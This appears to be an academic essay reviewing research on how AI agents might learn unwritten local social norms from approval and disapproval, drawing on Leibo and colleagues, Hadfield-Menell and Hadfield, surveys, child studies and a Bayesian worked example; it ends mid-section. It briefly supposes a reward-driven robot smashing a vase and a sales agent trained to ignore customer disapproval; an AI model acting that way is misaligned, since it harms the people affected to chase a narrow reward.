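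A written rule can survive without enforcement. Leibo and colleagues imagine a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour where the unwritten norm is to drive at 75, and other drivers may honk at anyone who keeps to the limit. They count both standards as norms because legal sanctions back the lower speed and informal ones back the higher. If the police and courts stopped enforcing speed limits, the posted limit would still be 65, but by their definition only driving at 75 would still be a norm.

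Disapproval can also come from dislike of the person. There is some evidence that people distinguish this from disapproval of what the person did. Leibo and colleagues cite a study by Mathew and Boyd (2014) of the Turkana, herders in Kenya who raid other groups for cattle. Participants heard about a warrior who had failed to contribute to a raid. They were more willing to endorse criticizing him or refusing to lend him an animal if the cause was cowardice than if it was lack of skill. A newcomer can try a similar comparison by checking whether the same people object when somebody else does the same thing.

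That check fails if the whole group shares the dislike. Suppose everyone at the bus stop scolds people for standing at the front only if they belong to a despised minority. The scolding is conventional and widespread, and it depends on who the actor is, which is part of the context, so it could support a norm under any of the definitions. The definitions identify what a group enforces but don't specify whose disapproval should count.

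People may also sanction others to show which side they are on. On social media, sharing an outraged post takes almost no effort, and a pile-on can make it seem that everyone agrees. Leibo and colleagues argue that onlookers learn what the sanctioners discourage regardless of why they sanction. That is probably true, but the onlookers may also greatly overestimate how many people object.

### Incentives or cues

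In Hadfield and Weingast's account, the seller delivers properly because cheating is unprofitable, whereas in Leibo and colleagues' account, having heard how people treat cheats could be enough. Leibo and colleagues do not deny that incentives affect behaviour, but they claim that pattern completion can explain everything that rewards explain with fewer assumptions, and is therefore the better theory by Occam's razor.

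Their strongest objection to models of incentives is that the results can depend on numbers nobody knows precisely. In the example above, if the seller's cost rose from 60 to 65, the joint boycott would no longer deter cheating, because cheating would save 65 and the two lost sales would be worth only 63. A modeller studying a real market would rarely know costs and preferences that accurately.

But their theory begins with a network that has already absorbed a culture, which is a large assumption. The researchers accept that their theory explains less about how culture began, whereas Hadfield and Weingast can explain how self-interested strangers might start to punish the same acts. If pattern completion can also imitate any behaviour that incentives produce, behaviour alone will seldom show which theory is right.

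People usually follow norms without thinking, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Bicchieri agrees that they do, but treats beliefs and desires as dispositions that people may notice only when something challenges them. Someone who tells the truth out of habit might reconsider after discovering that everyone else lies. The remark about the prime minister seems to support the explanation based on cues, since it doesn't harm the prime minister, but the friend may also take it as a warning about how people would react to similar behaviour. A better test would be the case of a traveller who doesn't mind tutting and will never return to the town. They have no incentive to queue, but might do so anyway because that is what passengers there do.

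Researchers can vary what a machine knows and is told to consider. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reproduced a 2016 experiment in which people sent more money to those who had punished a third party at their own expense, so punishing could benefit the punisher by earning trust. Agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, punished every time unless the researchers gave them distinct personas. They also trusted punishers and non-punishers equally until prompted to consider their partner's past behaviour. The uniform punishing looks more like a habit than a strategy, but the evidence is weak, especially since a prompt was enough to change how the agents used information about whether a partner had punished.

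The two accounts may apply to different stages of the same agent's training. A sales agent could learn in pretraining what a customer's disapproval looks like, then learn to ignore that disapproval if later training rewarded only sales.

### Whether the definition is circular

Leibo and colleagues define norms by sanctions, but they also hold that convention determines what counts as a sanction. People in one group may show disapproval by laughing nervously, and people in another by complaining loudly. One could therefore object that nobody could recognise a norm without already understanding the group's conventions.

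The definitions needn't be circular, because Leibo and colleagues define a convention without mentioning sanctions or norms. One convention can give a gesture its meaning, and another can determine which acts people direct it at. But the definitions are still circular if disapproving of an act means judging that it breaks a norm. If disapproving means only making the act less likely, even calling out that the bus is full counts as a sanction. The account needs some independent way to recognise disapproval. Anger and outrage might provide one, but the researchers suggest that people learn from others both what to be angry about and how to show it. This is less of a problem for Hadfield and Weingast, since a boycott costs the seller money whether or not the seller sees it as disapproval.

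Leibo and colleagues argue that newcomers can learn a group's local rules if they can already read signs of disapproval, which are usually shared more widely than the norms they enforce. They acknowledge that they assume this ability when they predict that newcomers will adopt a group's norms. They give the example of the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in the far north of Canada. Briggs misunderstood repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to use stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood. An agent trained on human writing would recognise many common signs of disapproval, but it could miss quiet local warnings as she did, and its hosts might switch it off before trying stronger sanctions.

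## Whether written rules and general training can be enough

If an agent might be switched off for misreading a sanction, its owner has good reason to tell it the norms beforehand. The argument for learning on the spot holds only if developers and owners cannot do this well enough.

### Why instructions run out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give several reasons why an agent's instructions, like an employment contract, will have gaps. People can't foresee every situation, and thinking through even the ones they can foresee takes time and effort. Some terms would be useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. Even an order for peas that specifies a weight, price and delivery date leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

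Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human mover whose contract also mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, expecting to be charged for breaking it, to lose the job or at least to feel ashamed. The designer could add a penalty for breaking things, but the penalty would be wrong if the boxes contained equipment for trauma patients and there was no time to go around. It might be right after all if the patients believed that the vase was sacred and that breaking it would stop them recovering. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that building a community's norms into an agent is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

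Adding more detail can also backfire. Economists have shown that rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on creative problem-solving. Similarly, a designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for accommodating other drivers, so a strong reward for speed could make the car less accommodating.

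The vase is a weaker example now than it was in 2018 because a language model already has the common sense that the robot lacked, as with the stray phone and the candy wrapper. It would probably handle both versions of the vase example sensibly. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the contract argument to language models, on the grounds that developers cannot specify the right reward for every possible input and output. But developers may not need to, because models generalise from examples. Something has to fill the gaps in incomplete instructions, and it could be general knowledge rather than local sanctions.

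Reasoning could also fill some gaps. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that agents treat rules as shortcuts to what the people affected would agree to, and reason about that agreement directly when a rule no longer fits. Such an agent could work out that a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles might not matter once the emergency is over, because the sign has a purpose it can reason from. This kind of reasoning helps much less with norms whose content is arbitrary.

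### Norms that cannot be worked out

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) describes a hypothetical AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

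A system that looked for the purpose of these customs would probably discard many of them as wasted effort. It would then be like the one man in the village who makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialise with them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call arbitrary norms "silly rules", meaning that following them brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. They stress that these rules may mean a great deal to the people who follow them. The Awá, for example, associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors. But no general principle would tell an outsider that Awá arrows should have dark feathers.

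An outsider may not be able to tell which norms are arbitrary. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* mentions groups in Latin America who add a handful of ash to the pot when they prepare maize. People generally explain this only as a tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. An agent that ignored every custom without an obvious purpose would leave out the ash.

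### Why groups keep arbitrary norms

Two sets of simulations suggest that arbitrary norms could be common because they help groups enforce their more important norms. If so, listing them all as exceptions may not be practical.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members. In each interaction, one member is a potential victim, another is a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. When the rule is arbitrary, the victim neither gains nor loses anything. Punishers lose a small amount each time to signal that they will punish. Members can leave for good and receive 0 from then on, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half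 of the members are punishers.

No member knows how many punishers there are. Each estimates the proportion as

α / (α + β)

where α rises by one whenever the member meets a punisher, and β rises by one whenever the member meets a non-punisher. The starting values represent how confident members are. In a long-established group they are 30 and 20, which gives an estimate of 0.6, and meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, or 0.59. After a shock to people's confidence they are 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 0.6, but one non-punisher now lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4. The member may then leave a group that is working well.

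Arbitrary norms let members learn more about how many others punish violations at little risk, because a victim loses nothing when somebody breaks one. The researchers added arbitrary interactions without reducing the number of important ones. In one test they lowered members' confidence but kept the true proportion of punishers at 60%. When 90% of interactions concerned arbitrary norms, about three-quarters of the groups still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer arbitrary norms lost most of their members even if they survived.

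The researchers also tried a proportion of 40%, at which members are better off leaving. Groups with many arbitrary norms then broke up sooner, which was the right outcome. But these advantages appeared only when signalling was a small burden. Confident groups had little left to learn, so extra arbitrary norms only made membership more burdensome and collapse more likely.

In that model, each member's willingness to punish was fixed. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) used neural networks that had to learn how to punish and when to comply. Eight agents at a time moved around a simulated landscape and ate coloured berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous. Eating it reduced the agent's reward to 1 point per berry, but the reduction began 100 time steps later, so the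 agent had difficulty learning which berry had caused the loss. Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

Some populations had no taboos, and firing the beam never brought a net gain. In others, the other agents saw any agent that ate the poisonous berry change colour, and whichever agent hit it with the beam made a net gain of 15 points. A third set of populations had this taboo and an identical one on a harmless berry.

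The agents avoided the poisonous berry better when it was taboo, and they earned more reward overall, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They earned still more when the harmless berry was taboo as well. Köster and colleagues explain that skill at punishing carries over from one taboo to another, whereas agents have to learn to avoid each berry separately. The harmless taboo gave the agents extra practice at spotting and punishing offenders, so punishment became effective sooner and they learned sooner to avoid the poisonous berry. In the 2020 version of the experiment, the benefit appeared in the middle stages of learning, which suggests that an arbitrary norm may be most useful while a group is still learning to enforce its norms.

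The experimenters chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers, so the result shows how a harmless taboo could have a net benefit, but not how a group would adopt one. Neither simulation shows how many arbitrary norms real groups have, but they give a reason to expect such norms to last where enforcement takes little effort and people are unsure whether others will enforce the important rules.

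Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that important rules tend to vary between places only when there is a reason, while arbitrary ones can vary for no reason. This difference makes norms somewhat easier to learn. An agent that learned the distinction in general training could assume that speeding is wrong in a new town, but check how people dress there. It could then concentrate on the norms that are hardest to predict.

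### Changing norms and distant raters

Norms also keep changing after training ends. Leibo and colleagues give the example of smoking in public, which became much less acceptable in a short time. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on children's stories could learn parenting norms 10 or 20 years out of date. Developers can deal with a large public change by releasing a new model or putting recent news in the context window, but they are less likely to notice when one forum stops tolerating a running joke.

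The people who rate a model's answers could correct some outdated habits, but they also have difficulty judging language from unfamiliar groups. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that people judge a text's toxicity more accurately when they share a social identity with its author. They also describe a post in which the drag queen Darienne Lake proudly called someone on *American Idol* a "bitch". Software often gives high toxicity scores to posts by drag queens because of words like this, which the community uses playfully or ironically. A paid rater who didn't know the community could easily make the same mistake, and a strict rubric might even require it.

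Developers could recruit raters from each community instead. Leibo and colleagues think that adapting a model to a group's norms may not take a prohibitive amount of data, if the data is good. Recruiting raters is a workable alternative to learning from sanctions on the spot, at least for communities where someone is willing to organise and pay for it.

### What models already know

For everyday manners in the United States, general training may already be enough. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of the 555 American participants (coincidentally the same number) rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked models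 to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, was off by 0.68 points on average, and every participant's own ratings were further than that from the group average. Participants had to answer in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates. The model still did better than 553 of the 555 participants. Three other models from 2025 did better than at least 96% of participants after rounding.

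But the participants gave their own judgments, whereas the models predicted the average judgment. Someone who thinks singing on a bus is fine may know that most people disagree, yet the comparison counts that opinion as an error. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people judge appropriateness, they are mostly reporting what they believe the shared standard is. This is plausible, but personal taste surely affects some ratings, and to that extent the comparison favors the models. It would be fairer to ask people to guess the average too.

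GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while participants rated it 6.43, perhaps because participants were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too low, though it may be the most considerate way to talk there. When one model misjudged a scenario, the others tended to misjudge it in the same direction, so checking with a second model would be a poor safeguard.

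Some of the same researchers have since found that models do much worse across cultures. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. For a given scenario, the models' estimates varied across societies less than half as much, on average, as people's average ratings did, so the models made societies look too similar.

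The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. Across societies, the models' estimates had average correlations with the survey results of 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. That would fit the idea that general training works best for norms that people discuss explicitly.

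When the researchers named no society, the models' answers closely resembled their answers for the United States. Prompting in local languages helped only modestly. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lacked knowledge of local norms or failed to use it, and newer models may do better. Still, if naming a country does so little to make a model's answers reflect how that country's norms differ, naming a particular care home would presumably do even less.

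Models may also misjudge how people respond to violations. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models' predictions with people's judgments and found that models expected observers to intervene and punish more than people did. In most settings, people usually do nothing about a violation. A model that expected more punishment could mistake their inaction for permission.

### Telling the model about the setting

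An operator, meaning whoever runs the app or robot, can tell the agent more than where it is being used. The manager of the care home could write a page of instructions covering the television rota, the routes to avoid and the start of the queue for snacks. These norms are unwritten only because nobody has taken the time to write them down. Writing the page would take little effort, and the residents would have to frown at the agent much less often.

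The manager would first have to notice the norms, though, and people take many of their own customs for granted. Some norms are also implicit, so people recognise a violation but cannot state the rule precisely. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. They expect written rules to work well for broad prohibitions, such as a ban on obscenity in an app, and less well for fine distinctions that depend on context.

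The operator could avoid this problem by supplying examples instead of rules, such as comments that a forum's moderators have removed. That might work very well, but the removals are sanctions, so the agent would still be learning from the group's disapproval, through a written record of it.

Laboratories also publish behaviour specifications, which describe how their models should act. These can rely on a model's judgment as well as on rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the constitution that Anthropic published for its models in 2026, which contrasts predictable rules with judgment that "can adapt to novel situations". A developer who relies on judgment has to give the model a sensible way of deciding how to act, but doesn't have to fix the right behaviour in advance. This answers much of the argument from incomplete contracts. A model with good judgment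 could deal with the sacred vase if it knew that the vase was sacred, but it could not learn that through judgment alone.

Leibo and colleagues describe several versions of pluralistic alignment. One trains a model to present a range of reasonable views, and another makes it steerable, so it can take on the perspective of a particular user or group. In one experiment, a system learned to predict how participants in an economic game would vote on ways of redistributing money. It used those predictions to design a policy that won a majority vote among new participants.

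Steering is the most useful of these for local norms, but it works only if the model has an accurate picture of the group, and the results from 90 societies suggest that models often lack one. Preferences are also different from norms. The residents of a care home might each prefer a different television channel and still all object when someone changes it out of turn. Wynn and colleagues similarly object that existing methods align models to individuals, or combinations of them, rather than to what happens within a group.

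### The norms that remain

The premise therefore holds for fewer norms than its supporters sometimes suggest. An agent needs local observation only for norms that it cannot infer from their purpose, that are not recorded where the model could find them, and that the operator has not noticed or cannot put into words. The ban on Wikipedia links in r/AskReddit probably met these conditions until researchers wrote about it. Tests of whether agents can learn norms often use invented, arbitrary ones because general training cannot supply the answer. None of the studies measures how many real norms meet these conditions.

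Norms about AI agents themselves may be another important case. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged how appropriate it was to divide money in various ways with someone who had no say. They rated most of the divisions as less appropriate when a language model made them on a person's behalf than when a person did. A model could therefore perfectly predict what people accept from each other and still misjudge what they will accept from a machine. Surveys could reveal some of these expectations, but people have had little time to form them, let alone write them down.

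An agent can learn from local observation without seeing sanctions, as in the silent bus stop example, but sanctions are especially useful for telling a norm from a habit. A robot could see that care home residents always sit in the same chairs, but unless it asked, it would find out whether anyone minded only when somebody took another resident's usual chair.

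## How people learn norms from approval and disapproval

By age three, many children object when somebody breaks a rule, even one they have just learned. But much of what they know about norms seems to come from what adults show and tell them, so child development is weak evidence for the view that agents should learn norms from sanctions because people do.

### Children who correct a puppet

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, invented games for 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. In one, called daxing, an adult put a building block on a board and pushed it into a gutter with a bat. The adult also tipped the board so the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a puppet called Max arrived, said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control version, the adult presented both methods as equally good and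 named neither, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

Three-year-olds often corrected Max when tipping was a mistake, with remarks such as "No! It does not go like this!", but rarely when it wasn't. Two-year-olds said less about how the game should go, but they also protested more when tipping was a mistake than when it wasn't, mostly by giving Max orders.

In a second experiment, every child learned a game that used building blocks, and Max then built something with the blocks instead of playing the game. Three-year-olds protested if Max had said he was joining the game, but hardly ever if he had said he would rather build. Two-year-olds showed a similar but less clear pattern with a simpler version. So by age three, and perhaps by two, children can treat the same act as wrong on one occasion and fine on another.

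Leibo and colleagues cite this research as evidence that young children infer norms and react against people who break them. But the children in this research did the sanctioning. They had learned the rules from an adult who demonstrated and explained them, and the design didn't require anyone to disapprove of the children.

It is also unclear what the protests mean. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, suggests that young children dislike what is unfamiliar, so they may resist a puppet's unexpected behaviour without any idea of what the puppet ought to do. The act's unfamiliarity can't explain the second experiment, because building is the most ordinary thing to do with blocks. Still, the children might have found it odd for building to follow an announcement about daxing. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules that define a game are not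 social norms. For example, someone who moves a rook diagonally is playing chess incorrectly but isn't being rude.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also infer rules that nobody has stated. In *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative and enforce their performance* (2012), the psychologist Ben Kenward had three- and five-year-olds and a puppet watch an adult do a task that included an unnecessary action. When the puppet left that action out, most of the children protested, even after the puppet had succeeded without it, so they can't have been objecting only because they expected the task to fail.

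Psychologists call copying unnecessary steps over-imitation, and they disagree about why people do it. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of the children copied an unnecessary action at least once, and older children did so more often. The children who copied an action also rated it as sillier than those who didn't copy it, so they were probably not confused about what it achieved. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, however, children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment copied useless actions even without any social interaction, which looks more like a general habit of copying everything.

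Both explanations may be partly true. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) found that preschoolers copied a helpful person and a wrongdoer equally at first, but preferred the helpful one once they realised there was more than one way to do the task.

Whether children copy an action depends partly on what they lose by doing so. Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues in which preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying meant a material loss. Wynn and colleagues did not find this kind of selectivity in language models. But four- to six-year-olds have also given up stickers to copy a sequence of actions faithfully when it looked like a ritual, while ignoring a sequence that involved a loss but did not look like a ritual.

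Over-imitation is a good way to learn arbitrary norms and customs that only look arbitrary. A child who copies every step of preparing maize will add the ash without being scolded or told why. But the child may also copy one cook's nervous habit.

### Watching, overhearing and listening to instructions

None of this research measures what share of their norms people learn in each way, but it does show that people can learn a norm quickly by watching. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, three-year-olds who have seen an adult use an object correctly only once will protest when it is used wrongly.

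Hearing what is common can have a similar effect. Heyes describes research in which children aged 4 to 13 learned that members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this with phrases such as "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries tended to find a questionable practice, such as paying cash to avoid tax, more justifiable the more common they thought it was. People therefore infer norms from mere habits, and it isn't obvious that agents should do the same.

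Babies seem to notice how people treat someone who behaves differently. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured 11-month-olds' pupils, which widen in surprise. The babies were surprised when others rejected an individual who had acted like everyone else, or welcomed one who had acted differently. But they were predicting the reaction from the behaviour, whereas learning a norm from a sanction requires inferring which behaviour caused the reaction.

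There is some evidence that people learn norms from approval and disapproval. Heyes argues that a child who sees another child hand over a toy and get a hug can learn to give, much as if the child had gotten the hug. In some experiments, adults rated faces or pieces of music and then found out whether other people agreed. Disagreement activated brain areas that process punishment, although a taste in music is not really a norm.

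Gossip can teach norms to people who saw neither the act nor the reaction. Children overhear much of it, and adults also reveal their attitudes in casual remarks without meaning to teach anything. For example, Western parents discussing a picture book with a child mention fairness more often when explaining why people should help members of their own group than when explaining why they should help outsiders. A child could learn from this that fairness matters and to whom it applies.

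Adults also tell children what to do and remind them to do it. The sharing paper reviews an experiment in which German children aged six to nine were more likely to share when the experimenter said they could share as they thought they ought to than when told they could share as they wished. The children already knew the norm, and a brief reminder made them more likely to follow it.

### How often people object

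In laboratory games, adults and some six-year-olds will accept a loss to punish a stranger who has treated someone else unfairly. Outside the laboratory, a newcomer may not be able to count on bystanders to make a group's norms plain in this way. In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala argued that there was little evidence of such punishment there, and Heyes reaches a similar conclusion from more recent work. In naturalistic experiments in Western countries, bystanders seldom accept a loss to punish someone when nobody is watching. People in small-scale societies rarely do so unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm. Players in a laboratory game may punish to impress the experimenter, who is always watching.

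Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, asked 257 adults in the Netherlands to complete a survey on their phones every evening for two weeks. Participants described behaviour they thought was wrong and what they had done about it.

| Response | All reported cases | Cases where the participant was present |
|---|---|---|
| Told someone else about it | 44.1% | 45.9% |
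| Confronted the offender | 35.4% | 42.6% |
| Avoided the offender | 34.8% | 37.4% |

The percentages overlap because one person could respond in several ways. Even when participants were present, they confronted the offender less than half the time. They stepped in much more often when they were the victims, and much less often when one stranger had wronged another. The survey may also overstate how readily people object, since a nightly reminder to look out for bad behaviour could have encouraged participants to confront offenders.

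The more wrong participants thought an act was, the less likely they were to confront the offender and the more likely to gossip about or avoid them. Molho and colleagues suggest that people are wary of retaliation from someone who has already done something serious. A mild direct reaction is therefore poor evidence to a learner that its offence was minor.

*Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* reports that people in countries with higher median incomes tend to consider gossip a more appropriate response to a norm violation, and physical confrontation a less appropriate one. If people act on these views, a care home robot in a rich country might learn more from staff gossip than from the residents it annoys, but only if it is allowed to listen to that gossip.

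### Whether a smile counts

Leibo and colleagues count smiles, frowns and gossip as sanctions, so they could fairly reply that the Dutch survey supports them. Gossip was the most common response in the survey, and their argument doesn't require sanctions to be open or costly. Their claim could still be refuted under this broad definition, because a child might learn a rule from an adult who showed no approval or disapproval.

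Their broadest definition covers too much, because it counts anything that makes an act less likely, even a request like Bob's about the apple. An adult who demonstrates daxing with a bat would then be sanctioning anyone who tips the board, and a remark about what music a group likes would be a sanction against other music. The claim that people learn norms from sanctions would be true, but it would mean only that people learn norms from other people. It would give an engineer no reason to prefer a resident's frown to a page of instructions from the manager.

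If sanctions have to express approval or disapproval, the claim that people learn norms from them is more useful but describes only part of how people learn. The evidence on children suggests that they can also learn a rule from a demonstration, an explanation or a report of what is usual. However, Heyes suggests that children copy adults partly because copying has earned them approval before. A child who learns a rule by imitation could therefore be relying on earlier smiles and hugs that had nothing to do with that rule.

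Sanctions may also matter more for maintaining norms than for teaching them. Most drivers learn the speed limit from road signs and lessons, but fewer would obey it if the police never fined anyone. Leibo's and Hadfield's groups could both be right that norms depend on sanctions even if newcomers mostly learn those norms in other ways. To argue that agents should learn from sanctions, they also need to show that sanctions provide something an agent can't get more easily by watching, reading or asking.

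### What an agent may lack

People also have a long time to learn. According to the sharing paper, differences between societies in how children share begin to grow at around age 7 to 10. By then, most children have spent years among much the same people. An agent may have read far more than any child, but it might have only a few days to learn the customs of one building.

An agent in a care home may also retain less of what happens there than a person would. Leibo and colleagues compare a model's context window to the brain's hippocampus, which quickly stores individual episodes, and its weights to the cortex, which changes slowly. During sleep, the brain replays episodes and gradually turns them into general knowledge, which they liken to fine-tuning. An agent that isn't fine-tuned on its experiences in the care home has to keep looking up notes about who frowned and when, and it may never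 acquire the kind of habit that lets a person lower their voice without thinking.

Many everyday sanctions depend on having a body. People look away, step back or change their tone, and an agent that receives only text will miss these reactions unless someone describes them. A robot with cameras could record them, but it might not be able to blush or look sorry. When a person looks embarrassed, others can see that they have understood the disapproval. Without a similar signal from a robot, people might keep scolding it after it has understood, or give up before it has.

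Shame also keeps a sanction effective after the person who gave it has left. Heyes argues that people learn shame and guilt from others, along with the norms themselves, and that these emotions motivate them to comply. An agent would need some other reason to act on last week's disapproval. For people, reputation is such a reason, because they will meet the same neighbours again. An agent might lose its memory between meetings or be one of a thousand identical copies, and its owner might suffer the loss of reputation instead. Copying could help by letting a correction to one agent reach them all, but it could also spread one care home's customs to every other care home.

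Finally, a child has people who are willing to correct it. Molho and colleagues found that participants were more likely to confront offenders whose welfare they valued, and more likely to gossip about or avoid those they valued less. Participants were also more likely to confront offenders who had less power than they did, so residents might be blunter with a robot than with each other. But parents keep correcting a child for years because they care how the child turns out, while residents who find a robot irritating may just avoid it.

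## How an agent can infer a norm from sanctions

A robot that people avoid instead of correcting gets few chances to learn, so it has to learn as much as it can from each reaction it sees. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, shows how much an ideal learner could learn from each reaction.

### Two people at a door

A newcomer watching the entrance to a club considers three possible rules: no entry by the left door, no entry while others queue, and no entry in red. It assumes that exactly one is in force and gives each a prior probability of one third. It also assumes that members scold people for 80% of violations and, by mistake or for an unrelated reason, for 5% of other acts.

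Someone in red enters by the left door when there is no queue, and the members scold them. If the rule is about the left door or about red, this was a violation, and the scolding had a probability of 0.8. If the rule is about queues, the probability was only 0.05. The newcomer multiplies each rule's prior by the probability of what happened under that rule, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. The equal priors cancel out, so the new probability of the left-door rule is

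0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.8) = 0.485

and the rule about red gets the same. Then someone in blue enters by the left door, again with no queue, and nobody objects. If the rule were about the left door, there would be only a 0.2 chance of the members letting this pass. Under either of the other rules, the chance would be 0.95.

| Possible rule | At the start | After members scold the person in red | After nobody scolds the person in blue |
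|---|---|---|---|
| No entry by the left door | 0.333 | 0.485 | 0.165 |
| No entry while others queue | 0.333 | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| No entry in red | 0.333 | 0.485 | 0.786 |

The scolding supported both rules equally, so the agent needed the uneventful entry to tell them apart. Unpunished behaviour is therefore evidence about a norm, and an agent that recorded only sanctions would discard much of what it observed.

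Silence is weaker evidence where people object less often. If members scolded people for only 30% of violations, the same two entries would give the rule about red a probability of 0.525 and the left-door rule 0.387. The agent would then need about five uneventful entries by people in blue to separate the two rules as well as one entry does above. Witnesses in the Dutch survey confronted offenders less than half the time, so a real newcomer might well need several such entries.

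The result also depends on which rules the newcomer thought of. Suppose it had considered a fourth, against entering by the left door in red. That rule fits both observations as well as the general ban on red does, and the two would tie as the most probable, at 0.44 each. A newcomer in a red coat could use the right door under the fourth rule but not under the general ban.

An agent therefore needs a source of candidate rules and a way to compare them with what it sees. Researchers have proposed very different methods for this, some of which don't use a list of rules.

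### An actor that completes a pattern

In Leibo and colleagues' model of human behaviour, an actor consists of a language model and a memory. The actor receives an observation in words and searches its memory for the most relevant entries. It may then answer some questions, such as what kind of situation this is, adding each answer to the text from which the language model produces the next answer. The language model then predicts what the person it is playing would do, and the actor does that. The actor stores the whole sequence in memory as a new entry.

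The example of Alice and the fruit shows what each part contributes. The actor playing Alice observes an apple and a banana, retrieves the facts that she is hungry and likes apples, and eats the apple. If there is a plate on the table instead of a banana, the actor needs no memory that plates are inedible, because the language model's weights already contain that knowledge. It would try a bite only if it had an explicit memory that this particular plate was edible. If the actor first asks how long it is until Alice's next meal, and the answer is that she has a feast in an hour, she may eat nothing.

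Leibo and colleagues place norms in the same two stores, memory and weights. An explicit norm, such as "It is forbidden to eat apples", starts in memory and affects behaviour only when the actor retrieves it. An implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone, is in the weights and affects behaviour without retrieval. Enough repetition can move a norm from memory into the weights. The researchers think implicit norms usually override explicit ones, because people can argue themselves out of a stated rule but not out of a habit. They compare this with the finding that changing a model's weights changes its behaviour more robustly than prompting does.

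This is a problem for an agent in a new community, because its general manners are in its weights, while the local norm is only in its context window, as a few recent memories. If the two conflict, the theory suggests that the agent will often follow its general manners, at least until somebody fine-tunes it on what it has seen.

At the club, remembering a scolding would make the actor less likely to enter in similar circumstances. An entry that nobody minded would serve as a precedent for walking in, so the actor can in principle use silence as well as sanctions. But nothing in the model makes the actor compare the person in red with the person in blue. It would have to retrieve both memories together and notice what differed. Whether it did so would depend on the language model and the questions the actor asked itself.

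Leibo and colleagues conjecture that a population of such actors will tend to maintain its established norms, because each sanction discourages violations and sets a precedent for sanctioning. They also conjecture that new actors who join the population will adopt its norms, because they will observe the sanctions.

For the second conjecture they cite *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, whose agents also answer a chain of questions before they act. But no agent in that study joins an established group. In one experiment, agents in groups of four decided how much to pay into a common fund and got new partners after each round. They paid in more when they could send gossip about another agent to that agent's future partners. In the human experiment that the researchers were trying to reproduce, people contributed still more when they could also vote to exclude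 someone. The agents showed this further increase only after the researchers had them ask themselves which strategy would earn the most in the long run. The experiment shows that sanctions can affect agents of this kind, but not that a newcomer will learn an existing norm. Wynn and colleagues tested something closer to that, and their agents mostly failed when they had only a memory of past interactions to learn from.

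### An agent with beliefs about the rules

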